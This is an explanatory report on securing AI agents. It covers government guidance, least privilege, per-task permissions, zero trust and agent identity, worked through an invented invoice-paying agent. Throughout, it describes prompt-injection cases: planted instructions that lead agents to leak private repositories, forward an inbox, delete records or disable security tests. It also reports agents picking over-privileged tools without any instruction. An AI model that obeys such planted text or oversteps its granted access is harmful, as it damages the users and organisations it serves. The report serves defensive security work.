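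But the agencies also admit that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. For example, some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and a company that reviews its staff's accounts every quarter would miss a sub-agent that existed for one afternoon. They add that existing catalogues of AI threats may miss attacks unique to agents because they focus on language models or misuse of platforms. Current evaluations can also overlook critical problems, making it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

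The agencies' two positions are compatible if "framework" means the organisation's overall process for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and responding to incidents. That process can stay the same while individual controls change. The guidance names many of the controls but gives few thresholds. For example, it calls for the minimum privileges a task requires but leaves each organisation to work out what that minimum is.

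### NIST's control overlays

Before NIST asked for comments, it had begun a project to extend its existing controls. Its publication SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" together with enhancements and guidance.

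To write an overlay, NIST can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for the risks in question, add advice on implementation, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, if a control requires an organisation to review privileges at an interval it chooses, an overlay for agents could set that interval at one week.

The August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST aimed to develop the overlays one use at a time and to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, a category that does not include agents.

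NIST has not published either of the agent overlays, the material that respondents most wanted. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposals on 20 October 2026, fourteen months after the concept paper. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day to comply with the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI". Without the overlays, a security team that applies SP 800-53 has to decide for itself how a control written for user accounts applies to an agent. Even a finished overlay would leave teams some choice, since NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

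NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists another extension, an update to NIST's incident response guidelines, as future work.

### Three measures of what an agent could do

A company with several agents needs some way to decide which ones call for the strictest controls. OpenAI's guide from August 2026 proposes three measures:

- The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
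- The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after all enforced controls.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

OpenAI gives no formula, so this calculation for the invoice agent uses invented figures. Suppose the supplier payments account holds $600,000, the agent can make a payment every 30 seconds, and a clerk checks the account each morning. The agent's payment rule doesn't restrict who can be paid, so money can go to any bank account. Each payment includes a short reference that the recipient can read.

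The agent can reach the supplier mailbox, the purchase-order database and the payments account. It can send money to any bank account that accepts the company's payments. Less obviously, it can also use the payment references to send text to whoever receives the money.

The maximum completed effect follows from the limit on each payment:

$600,000 ÷ $10,000 = 60 payments

60 × 30 seconds = 30 minutes

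An agent that goes wrong in the evening can therefore empty the account long before the clerk arrives. The maximum completed effect should include all losses up to the point where a person or a different rule could stop the sequence, rather than just a single payment of $10,000. The payment interface checks every request, but these checks are not independent decisions because it would approve all sixty payments by the same rule, without considering the total.

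The effective blast radius includes this $600,000 and other harm. The agent could disclose one supplier's prices to another through the payment references, and genuine suppliers would go unpaid while the account was empty.

Suppose the company adds two controls. The interface pays only suppliers already in the company's records, and after every $25,000 in payments it stops until a clerk releases the next $25,000.

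| Measure | Limit on each payment only | With the two added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Mailbox, database and payments account; any bank account as a destination | Same data and account; only known suppliers as destinations |
| Effective blast radius | $600,000, disclosure to anyone, unpaid suppliers | $25,000 for each release, disclosure to known suppliers |
| Maximum completed effect | $600,000 | $25,000 |

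The maximum completed effect falls by a factor of 24. The effective blast radius also shrinks, but it can exceed $25,000 if the clerk releases more money without noticing a problem. The agent can still read the whole mailbox. OpenAI similarly points out that, for an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval for each message limits what the agent can send but does not undo its reading of sensitive records or stop data from leaving by other permitted routes.

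The added controls take up staff time. If the company normally pays $60,000 a day, a clerk has to release money two or three times a day. Raising the threshold to $60,000 would reduce this to about once a day, but it would also more than double the amount the agent could pay out between releases.

These measures work best for financial losses, which share a common unit. Comparing a $25,000 loss with the disclosure of a customer's medical records still takes judgement. All three measures leave out probability, so an agent that errs once a year can have the same maximum completed effect as one that errs every day.

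### The two kinds of requirement side by side

| | Model-centric requirements | Action-centric requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Protected object | Training data, weights, inputs and outputs | The money, records and systems that the agent can affect |
| Assumed attacker | Someone who steals weights, poisons data or crafts inputs | None necessary; the cause may be an attacker, an error or the model's own choice |
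| Point of enforcement | Data collection, training, weight storage, input checks | Harness, tools, payment interface, network |
| Test of compliance | Compare hashes, try to steal the weights, measure accuracy under a named attack | Attempt a forbidden action with the agent's credentials and confirm that the system refuses it |

NIST, NSA and CISA have a separate category, "SI control incident", for agents that break their operator's limits without instruction, and it shows the difference in assumed attackers most clearly. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. An agent that gets around a payment limit on its own therefore causes a control incident, but one that does so because of a planted email does not. The distinction matters to investigators, but a payment interface that enforces its limit blocks the request in either case.

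OpenAI recommends enforcing a limit as close as possible to the effect it is meant to prevent. A limit in the harness covers only the requests that pass through it. If a thief copies the invoice agent's credential and uses it from another computer, the request bypasses the harness but still reaches the payment interface.

Action-centric requirements are often easier to test. To check the $10,000 limit, a tester can use the agent's credential to request a payment of $10,001. The test takes a minute and needs no model. Its result still holds if the company switches models, whereas the company would have to measure accuracy under attack again after the switch.

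But this test shows only that the interface enforces the rule, and the rule itself may be poor. The invoice agent would pass and could still empty the account. OpenAI therefore recommends testing permissions in combination as well as separately. A tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages outside the company may each be acceptable, but together they let an agent leak the data. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, not counting longer sequences.

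### Least privilege in two directions

The earlier documents used least privilege mostly to control access to the model, but guidance for agents also uses it to limit the model's own access to data and systems. The six agencies' examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

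OWASP's 2023 list and ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 had already applied the rule in this second direction, so only the emphasis has reversed. The six agencies now call strict adherence to least privilege "critical" for agents. Their rules detail how narrow a permission should be and how long it should last.

The older use of the rule continues, and sometimes both uses apply to the same system. At a company that develops AI, a coding agent may work on the servers that store training data or weights. Limiting that agent's permissions then also protects the model. Older rules need some rewording to cover this case, because they were written on the assumption that only people would have access. For example, Booth and colleagues suggested that developers consider preventing all *human* access to weights, which, read literally, would not apply to a coding agent.

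### Why model requirements still apply

The six agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. This is true of the worst case but not of how often things go wrong. Suppose the invoice agent handles 4,000 invoices a year and gets one in a thousand badly wrong, in unrelated errors that each lead to one bad payment. The expected loss is at most

4,000 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $40,000 a year

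Halving either the error rate or the limit on each payment would halve this figure, but a $5,000 limit would also block the genuine $6,200 invoice. Tightening permissions eventually stops the agent from doing its job, while improving the model's accuracy reduces losses without blocking legitimate work.

The calculation fails if errors are related. A backdoor or a planted instruction could make the model request sixty bad payments in one evening, which its normal error rate would not predict. Model-centric requirements make such an attack less likely to succeed, and action-centric requirements limit the loss if it does.

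Agents are also exposed to the older attacks. The six agencies point out that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, and they list data poisoning and adversarial examples among the ways to manipulate an agent. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, and includes a separate index of the attacks. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST's planned overlays cover training data and model weights as well as the uses of agents.

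Some controls on an agent's actions themselves depend on models. The six agencies recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. A planted instruction that fools the first agent may also fool the second, particularly if both run on the same model. OpenAI therefore treats a reviewing model's verdict as advice. The verdict can lead to a request for human approval, but it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

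## Least privilege for agents

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for secure systems in 1975, and Li and colleagues consider them still relevant to agents. One of the eight is least privilege, which is control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53.

Organisations usually apply least privilege to human staff by role instead of by task. Every accounts clerk gets the same permissions, because reissuing them for each invoice would take too long. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents don't need this compromise. Their tasks arrive as text, so software can read each one and set permissions for it.

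### One invoice, step by step

A company that applied the rule strictly to the invoice agent would handle the $6,200 invoice like this:

1. Trusted software lists what the task needs: read one email, look up one purchase order and pay one supplier up to $6,200.
2. The harness offers the model only the tools for those three actions and blocks every other call by default.
3. A credential service issues a token that works only for this supplier and this amount, and that expires after ten minutes.
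4. The agent runs in a sandbox, where it can open only the invoice's own folder and connect only to the mail server, the order database and the payment interface.
5. When the task ends, the service revokes the token and the harness deletes the sandbox.

The agent could no longer make forty payments of $9,500 in one evening, because each token covers a single payment. But if every incoming email starts a task, someone can cause forty tokens to be issued by sending forty false invoices. The software in step 1 therefore has to take the supplier and the amount from the purchase order, not the email.

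OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for step 3. The system creates a token for the task that records who requested the work and its permitted scope. It then exchanges that token for narrower credentials, each valid for only one action on one resource. These credentials stay outside the model's context, so a planted instruction can't get the model to repeat them.

The sandbox in step 4 matters most when an agent can run commands. An agent whose only tool is "run a command" can still do almost anything the computer can do. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. A sandbox limits the files, network connections and other programs that those commands can reach.

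Step 5 requires more than stopping the agent. OpenAI notes that a token may remain valid at another service after the task ends, and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete, and want operators to withdraw any extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them ends. Neither measure clears the agent's context of information it has already read.

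OpenAI illustrates these limits with a coding agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it may not merge the change into the product. It then finds instructions in the project's files to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Rules on the project itself block both actions. The agent could still waste time or propose a harmful change, but no change reaches the product without a further decision.

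### The excess in a fixed grant

It is simpler to give an agent one fixed set of permissions that covers everything it might have to do. Let *N*(*t*) be the set of permissions that task *t* needs, and *G* the set the agent holds. The excess is

*G* − *N*(*t*)

that is, every permission in *G* that the task does not need. Suppose the invoice agent gets two more jobs, updating suppliers' bank details and writing a weekly spending report:

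| Permission | Pay an invoice | Update bank details | Write the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier mailbox | Needed | Needed | |
| Search purchase orders | Needed | | Needed |
| Make a payment | Needed | | |
| Search supplier records | | Needed | |
| Edit supplier records | | Needed | |
| Send email | | Needed | |
| Write to reports folder | | | Needed |
| Permissions needed | 3 | 4 | 2 |
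| Excess if the agent holds all 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

No task needs more than four permissions, but a fixed grant *G* has to contain all seven. Each new kind of task can add permissions to *G* but never removes any, so the excess permissions for older tasks can only grow.

The kind of unnecessary permissions an agent has matters more than the number. For example, an agent paying an invoice might also be able to edit supplier records. An instruction planted in the invoice could then make the agent replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's and send a payment that looks normal.

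### How over-privileged agents are in practice

Measuring excess privilege in deployed agents requires knowing what each real task needed, but researchers have mostly measured how much agents and their tools can access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) covers 2,562 plugins for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. Such plugins typically run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation. This access is powerful but not necessarily excessive, since a web-search plugin, for example, has to use the network.

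*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to the MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents) of the code-hosting service GitHub, using a broad, older type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. If the user has 50 repositories, the task needs two of about 2,000 available combinations of tool and repository.

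Attackers can exploit an agent that has more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that only allowed reading the public repository would have prevented this, but the agent would need write access if the user next asked it to fix a bug.

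Agents' unpredictability only partly explains why people give them too much access. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. These workflows are conventional automation, with steps that developers fix in advance, so people grant too much access even when they could work out exactly what a program needs. This fits Lampson's observation that excess access goes unnoticed.

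*AgentBound* (2025) describes a tool that generates a list of the permissions an MCP server uses. Across 48 servers and 17 possible permissions, its lists agreed with ones written by people in 787 of 816 cases (96%), and for 28 servers the lists were identical. But each list is still a fixed grant that has to cover every task anyone might use the server for.

Agents also use excess permissions when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a lower-privilege tool would be enough, and 6 of them chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of the scenarios. Temporary failures made this worse. For example, an agent whose read-only tool times out may try the administrator's tool next.

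Telling a model each tool's privilege level makes it somewhat less likely to choose an over-privileged one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by running the same scenarios on eight models with privilege levels added to the tool descriptions. In the model that improved most, over-privileged choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. With an added instruction to prefer low privileges, even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

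Models resist deliberate attacks even less well. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports 500 attacks on each of four models in two kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose its next step after each result, and 79.05% when it planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's. A company therefore can't rely on a better model not to use permissions it doesn't need.

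### Permissions that nobody rechecks

In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an agent's existing permissions become more dangerous over time. The company gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and evaluated its permissions only once, at deployment. The danger grows because other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions without checking them. The agencies use the scenario to introduce "scope creep", although the agent's own permissions never expand.

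By the time an attacker compromises a minor tool in the workflow, the same permissions can allow more damage than they did on the first day. The attacker then uses the agent as a confused deputy, a privileged program induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. A quarterly permissions review might have caught the broad access to contracts, but a reviewer who looked only at the agent's own permissions would have missed the other agents' growing trust in it.

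Permissions can also grow without anyone granting them. Almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools as soon as a server offers them, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). If an update adds a tool that deletes repositories, the agent gains it without the user's approval or knowledge. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, servers also request more permissions for new features but never give them up when developers retire old ones.

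OpenAI's answer is to block newly exposed actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest also using the agent's history of permission use and requests. If the agent has not used a permission for some time, the system proposes removing it. If the agent keeps requesting the same extra permission, the system proposes making it permanent. A person decides in both cases, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but not that it is safe to grant permanently.

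### Setting permissions for each task

Reviews can remove some unneeded permissions from an agent's fixed set, but only setting permissions for each task can remove them all. This is difficult because an agent chooses its steps as it runs, so nobody knows at the start which permissions the task will need.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the agent needs only to find that email. The email asks it to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent now also needs to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both the legitimate reason for more permissions and the malicious one arrive in text returned by a tool.

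Any estimate *E*(*t*) of the permissions a task needs can be wrong in two ways:

- *E*(*t*) − *N*(*t*) is the over-grant, the permissions that the agent receives without needing them. An attacker can use these.
- *N*(*t*) − *E*(*t*) is the under-grant, the permissions that the task needs and the agent lacks. If there are any, the task fails or a person has to step in.

Attack tests reveal only the first kind of error. As *MetaPermit* (2026) notes, a defence that stops the agent from doing anything will also stop nearly every attack.

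#### Progent

Progent is a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. The rules cover arguments as well as tool names, so a rule might allow Slack messages to Alice but to nobody else. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. A conventional program, called an SMT solver, then compares the old and new rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, the new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

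*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Any other change needs approval. In the email example, the permission to post to Slack would need approval, but restricting the posts to Alice would not.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios:

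| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first rules only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, updates with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, updates with every expansion approved | 3.9% |

The Progent paper reports that agents with Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents without it, or slightly fewer for some models. A simpler defence that removed whole tools before the task began lost more tasks and let more attacks through. Such a defence must allow all use of email or none, even if a task needs only some.

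The 1.0% is impressive, but the solver's check did not contribute to it, because the simulated user in that test approved every expansion. The attacks failed mostly because the model that wrote the rules seldom asked for the permissions an attacker needed. Another model might ask for them more often, or a cleverer planted instruction might lead the same model to do so. The 2.5% is more reassuring in this respect, since no outsider's text could influence those rules. Li and colleagues also warn that fixed benchmarks can make defences look too good, because real attackers adapt.

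The AgentDojo test was also less strict than least privilege requires. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so agents could still read some data they didn't need. On ASB, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions were so close to those of legitimate tools that a person would also have struggled to tell them apart.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies a further limit of Progent, which controls only tool calls and so does not prevent attacks on what the agent writes. A planted instruction could make the invoice agent tell a clerk that it has verified a false invoice, and the clerk might then pay it.

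Outside a benchmark, somebody has to approve the expansions. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the work would be light, but people may not do it carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which users wrote their own rules in advance. Most of the rules were simply "ask", and users had approved most of the overreach that went ahead.

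#### A classifier for permissions

Noyan measured over-grants and under-grants. His dataset has 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. He compared three classifiers on 100 of these tasks. The first used word frequencies, the second was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples, and the third was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that he trained on the other 500 tasks.

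| Classifier | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No configuration met both conditions. If a company used RoBERTa-large to enforce permissions, about one task in five would fail or go to a person.

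The benefit over role-based permissions was still large. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured the share of the total weight that the system withheld. Limits for each department withheld 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The measure favors strict systems because it also counts needed permissions that were wrongly withheld, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

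Noyan did not test attacks, and he assumes that the task description is trustworthy. If an attacker can write part of it, the classifier will grant whatever the false description calls for. That is a serious weakness for the invoice agent, whose tasks begin with suppliers' emails.

A quarter of the over-grants involved a single permission, reading the database, which covered both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than a better classifier. Li and colleagues warn that fine-grained permissions need complicated policies that are hard to write, check and maintain. They would start from roles and add limits on the total risk an agent may take. A sensible compromise is to split only the few permissions that cause most of the risk.

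### Combinations of harmless permissions

Even a perfect list of needs can contain a dangerous combination. An agent with 20 permissions has

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190

pairs to review, and 1,140 groups of three. Reading customer records and sending email is one harmless-looking pair that can leak data.

An agent is most useful to an attacker when it can access private data, read content that outsiders can write, and send information out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker plants an instruction in the content the agent reads, and the agent follows it by collecting the private data and sending it out.

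One remedy is to ban the worst pairs of permissions. Noyan wrote three bans for his invented company. One stopped any agent that could read the database from also making web requests, except in the data department, which needs both. When the RoBERTa-large classifier had already narrowed the permissions, the bans were never triggered. Noyan also tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. They reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

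Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the banned pair. The agents held both only because their department did. A system that blocked an agent only when it had used one permission and then tried to use the other would, in principle, not have blocked those 56 tasks. Noyan has not tested this version.

A system that lets an agent gain and give up permissions during a session must record what the agent has already had access to. Otherwise, an agent could read private files, give up its permission to read them, and then ask for permission to publish. It would never hold both permissions at once, but what it read would still be in its context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that each session record whether the agent has had access to untrusted input, to sensitive data, and to a channel for sending information out or changing other systems. The record lasts until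 someone discards the agent's context, and no session may have access to all three.

They would also make extra permissions more expensive as an agent approaches the limit. The agent borrows each permission for a limited time and pays for it from a budget that slowly refills. If φ (phi) is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has, the system multiplies the price by

1 ÷ (1 − φ)

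The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

In a simulated attack, an agent summarises the issues in a public repository and follows a planted instruction to publish the user's private code. It gets read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The system refuses its requests to write to the public repository, first while it holds the private code and again after its read access has ended. The simulation illustrates the rules and is not a test of a working system. It also assumes that every tool is labelled correctly. The limit fails if a tool can secretly send data out but is labelled as unable to.

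The limit would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, because the agent reads untrusted supplier emails and confidential purchase orders and also sends payments. The company would have to approve an exception for each payment, divide the work between separate agents, or use data-flow rules, which track the data rather than the permissions.

### Least agency

In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents. The list came with a new principle, "least agency", which means granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks", according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. OWASP's 2023 entry on "Excessive Agency" had already named excessive autonomy as one of three causes, so the idea was not entirely new.

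Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, and least agency limits how much it decides for itself. Two invoice agents could have the same permissions but differ in agency. One chooses its own steps, retries failed payments and decides what to do about a missing purchase order. The other follows a fixed sequence in which the model only reads the supplier and amount from the invoice, and conventional software looks up the order and requests the payment.

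The second design also makes least privilege much easier to apply. If the steps are fixed, the company knows *N*(*t*) before the task begins and doesn't need a model to estimate it.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack that works because the agent has too much discretion. A tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker persuades the agent that current records are old. The agent deletes them, then emails the summary and the affected data outside the company, and it has permission for every step. If the tool accepted only a cut-off date and compared it with the date stored in each record, the agent would not have to judge which records are old.

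Autonomy is harder to measure than permissions. A tester can check a payment limit by requesting $10,001, but no test that simple shows whether an agent has more discretion than it needs. Reducing autonomy also makes an agent less useful. The invoice agent with the fixed sequence can't handle an invoice that covers two purchase orders, so that invoice goes back to a clerk.

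## Zero trust and agent identity

Narrow permissions help only if some component verifies who sent each request and checks that the permissions allow it. Companies used to check requests mostly at the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move around fairly freely. Zero trust drops the assumption that whatever is inside the network is safe.

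NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) is the standard account of zero trust. It divides the work of Lampson's guard between two components. A policy enforcement point intercepts each request to a resource, and a policy decision point decides whether to allow it. The enforcement point then carries out the decision. A company can place enforcement points in front of its mail server, database and payment interface and have them all consult the same decision point, so it only has to change a rule once.

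The decision point considers:

- **Identity:** who or what is asking, and how strong the proof is
- **Resource:** how sensitive it is, and what its owner requires
- **Context:** for example the time, the state of the requesting device, the requester's recent behaviour and any current threats

Under zero trust, permission to use one resource does not carry over to another. SP 800-207 calls for access to be granted per session and allows the check to happen a little before the session starts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies are stricter about agents and want a central decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request.

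Many organisations are still working towards the older standard. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026, only five had addressed the federal guidance GAO selected. Officials at the others cited reasons including limited staff and funding. GAO assessed plans, so its figures don't show how many systems check each request.

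### One payment and its four credentials

Suppose a clerk named Dana asks the invoice agent to pay the invoices that arrived this morning. The arrangement below is invented, but it follows the main recommendations in the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). The foundation is a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards.

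1. Dana signs in with a password and a security key. The company's identity service issues a login token that names her.
2. The server running the agent confirms which program it has started, and the identity service issues that program its own certificate.
3. The harness presents both credentials to a token service and receives a task token. This token records that the invoice agent is acting for Dana and that the task is to pay this morning's invoices.
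4. The model finds the purchase order for a $6,200 invoice and requests a payment. A gateway between the harness and the tools exchanges the task token for a payment token, which covers one payment of up to $6,200 to that supplier.
5. The payment interface, acting as the enforcement point, sends the request to the decision point. The decision point confirms that the token belongs to this agent, that Dana and the agent may both pay suppliers, and that the amount is within the limit. It answers "allow".
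6. The payment interface sends the money and marks the payment token as used. The next invoice needs a new token and a new decision.

| Credential | Whom it identifies | Where it works | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login token | Dana | Company's identity and token services | One working day |
| Agent's certificate | The invoice agent | Company's token service, gateway and payment interface | One hour |
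| Task token | The agent, acting for Dana | Gateway | 30 minutes |
| Payment token | The agent, acting for Dana | Payment interface, for one payment | Two minutes |

The exchange in step 4 uses an extension of OAuth, the standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without learning that person's password. This example uses delegation, so the token names both Dana and the agent. The extension also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Dana.

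Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. The OpenID Foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store agent tokens that lasted four months. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, also recommends an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key. A copied token is useless without that key.

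In practice, this chain of credentials often breaks when the agent calls a tool. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation reported that MCP implementations authenticated only the connection and passed on no information about the user, the agent or what the agent was authorised to do. A payment interface connected this way could identify the server that contacted it but could not trace the request to Dana's task.

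Access to the model can be another weak point. At the time of the filing, most model providers still required a static API key, a secret that works until someone revokes it. A company could either let its agents hold these keys or run an extra gateway to keep the keys away from them.

### Why an agent should not borrow a person's login

The OpenID Foundation considers letting an agent log in with a person's password the most pressing security threat to agents today. Its most important recommendation is to give agents their own identities, although sharing a password is much quicker. Its members report that AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems as a partner of the firm to examine possible acquisitions. At some insurance companies, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

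Borrowed logins make it hard to establish afterwards who did what, but they also weaken controls that operate at the time:

- **Permissions:** The agent gets all of Dana's access. If she can also open payroll records, so can the agent.
- **Monitoring:** Software that looks for hijacked accounts assumes that each login belongs to one person with fairly steady habits. An agent may make thousands of requests an hour. If the security team raises its alarm thresholds to accommodate the agent, a thief using Dana's password becomes harder to notice.
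- **Revocation:** The company can't shut the agent out without also locking Dana out. With separate identities it could revoke only the agent's.

The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own key, which avoids these problems. They also want operators to keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key not in it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running.

A registry doesn't help if an employee gives her password to an agent on her own laptop, because only her login is visible to the company's services. NIST acknowledges that the problem is even harder with consumers, since a company has little or no control over its customers' agents. It argues that the secure option also has to be the easy one.

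Agents may not yet have a secure way to act for customers online. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group whose comments the Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarised, points out that websites mostly use bot detection to block automation and have no reliable way to recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. This gives customers a reason to let their agents pose as them. The coalition wants a way for people to delegate specific tasks without exposing their credentials.

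It is also unclear what an agent's identity should include. The OpenID Foundation distinguishes five identities in one system: the software, the running copy of it, its instructions and other context, the holder of the credential, and the person or organisation the agent acts for. Two agents can use the same model but behave very differently because their instructions differ, and current identity systems can't represent that difference. If the company rewrote the invoice agent's instructions, the agent could keep the same certificate.

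Among other measures, the six agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would reveal that an attacker had replaced the program, but it would not detect a planted instruction, which changes the text in the agent's context without changing the code.

### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products. In February 2026 it proposed doing this for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed existing standards that the project might adapt. Most of them have an obvious use in Dana's payment:

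| Standard | What it does | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens that authorise access | Task and payment tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Carries information about a login | Dana's login token |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | The agent's certificate |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing the agent everywhere when the company retires it |
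| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes | The decision point's rules |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools, using OAuth for authorisation | Connections to the database and payment interface |

The project would also apply SP 800-207 and NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a consensus among respondents that SP 800-63 is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. One reason, according to the OpenID Foundation, is that NIST wrote the part on protecting credentials with human users in mind.

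The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation, such as those that help with office work, analyse security data or develop software. It initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. The invoice agent would be in scope, but a supplier's agent that wrote to it would not.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues also asked for comments on questions that the standards leave open. They asked whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, and how it can prove its authority for one specific action. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user who is allowed to see each source may not be allowed to see the combined result.

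Comments closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk on 10 November. The listing still described the demonstration project as "planned". On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

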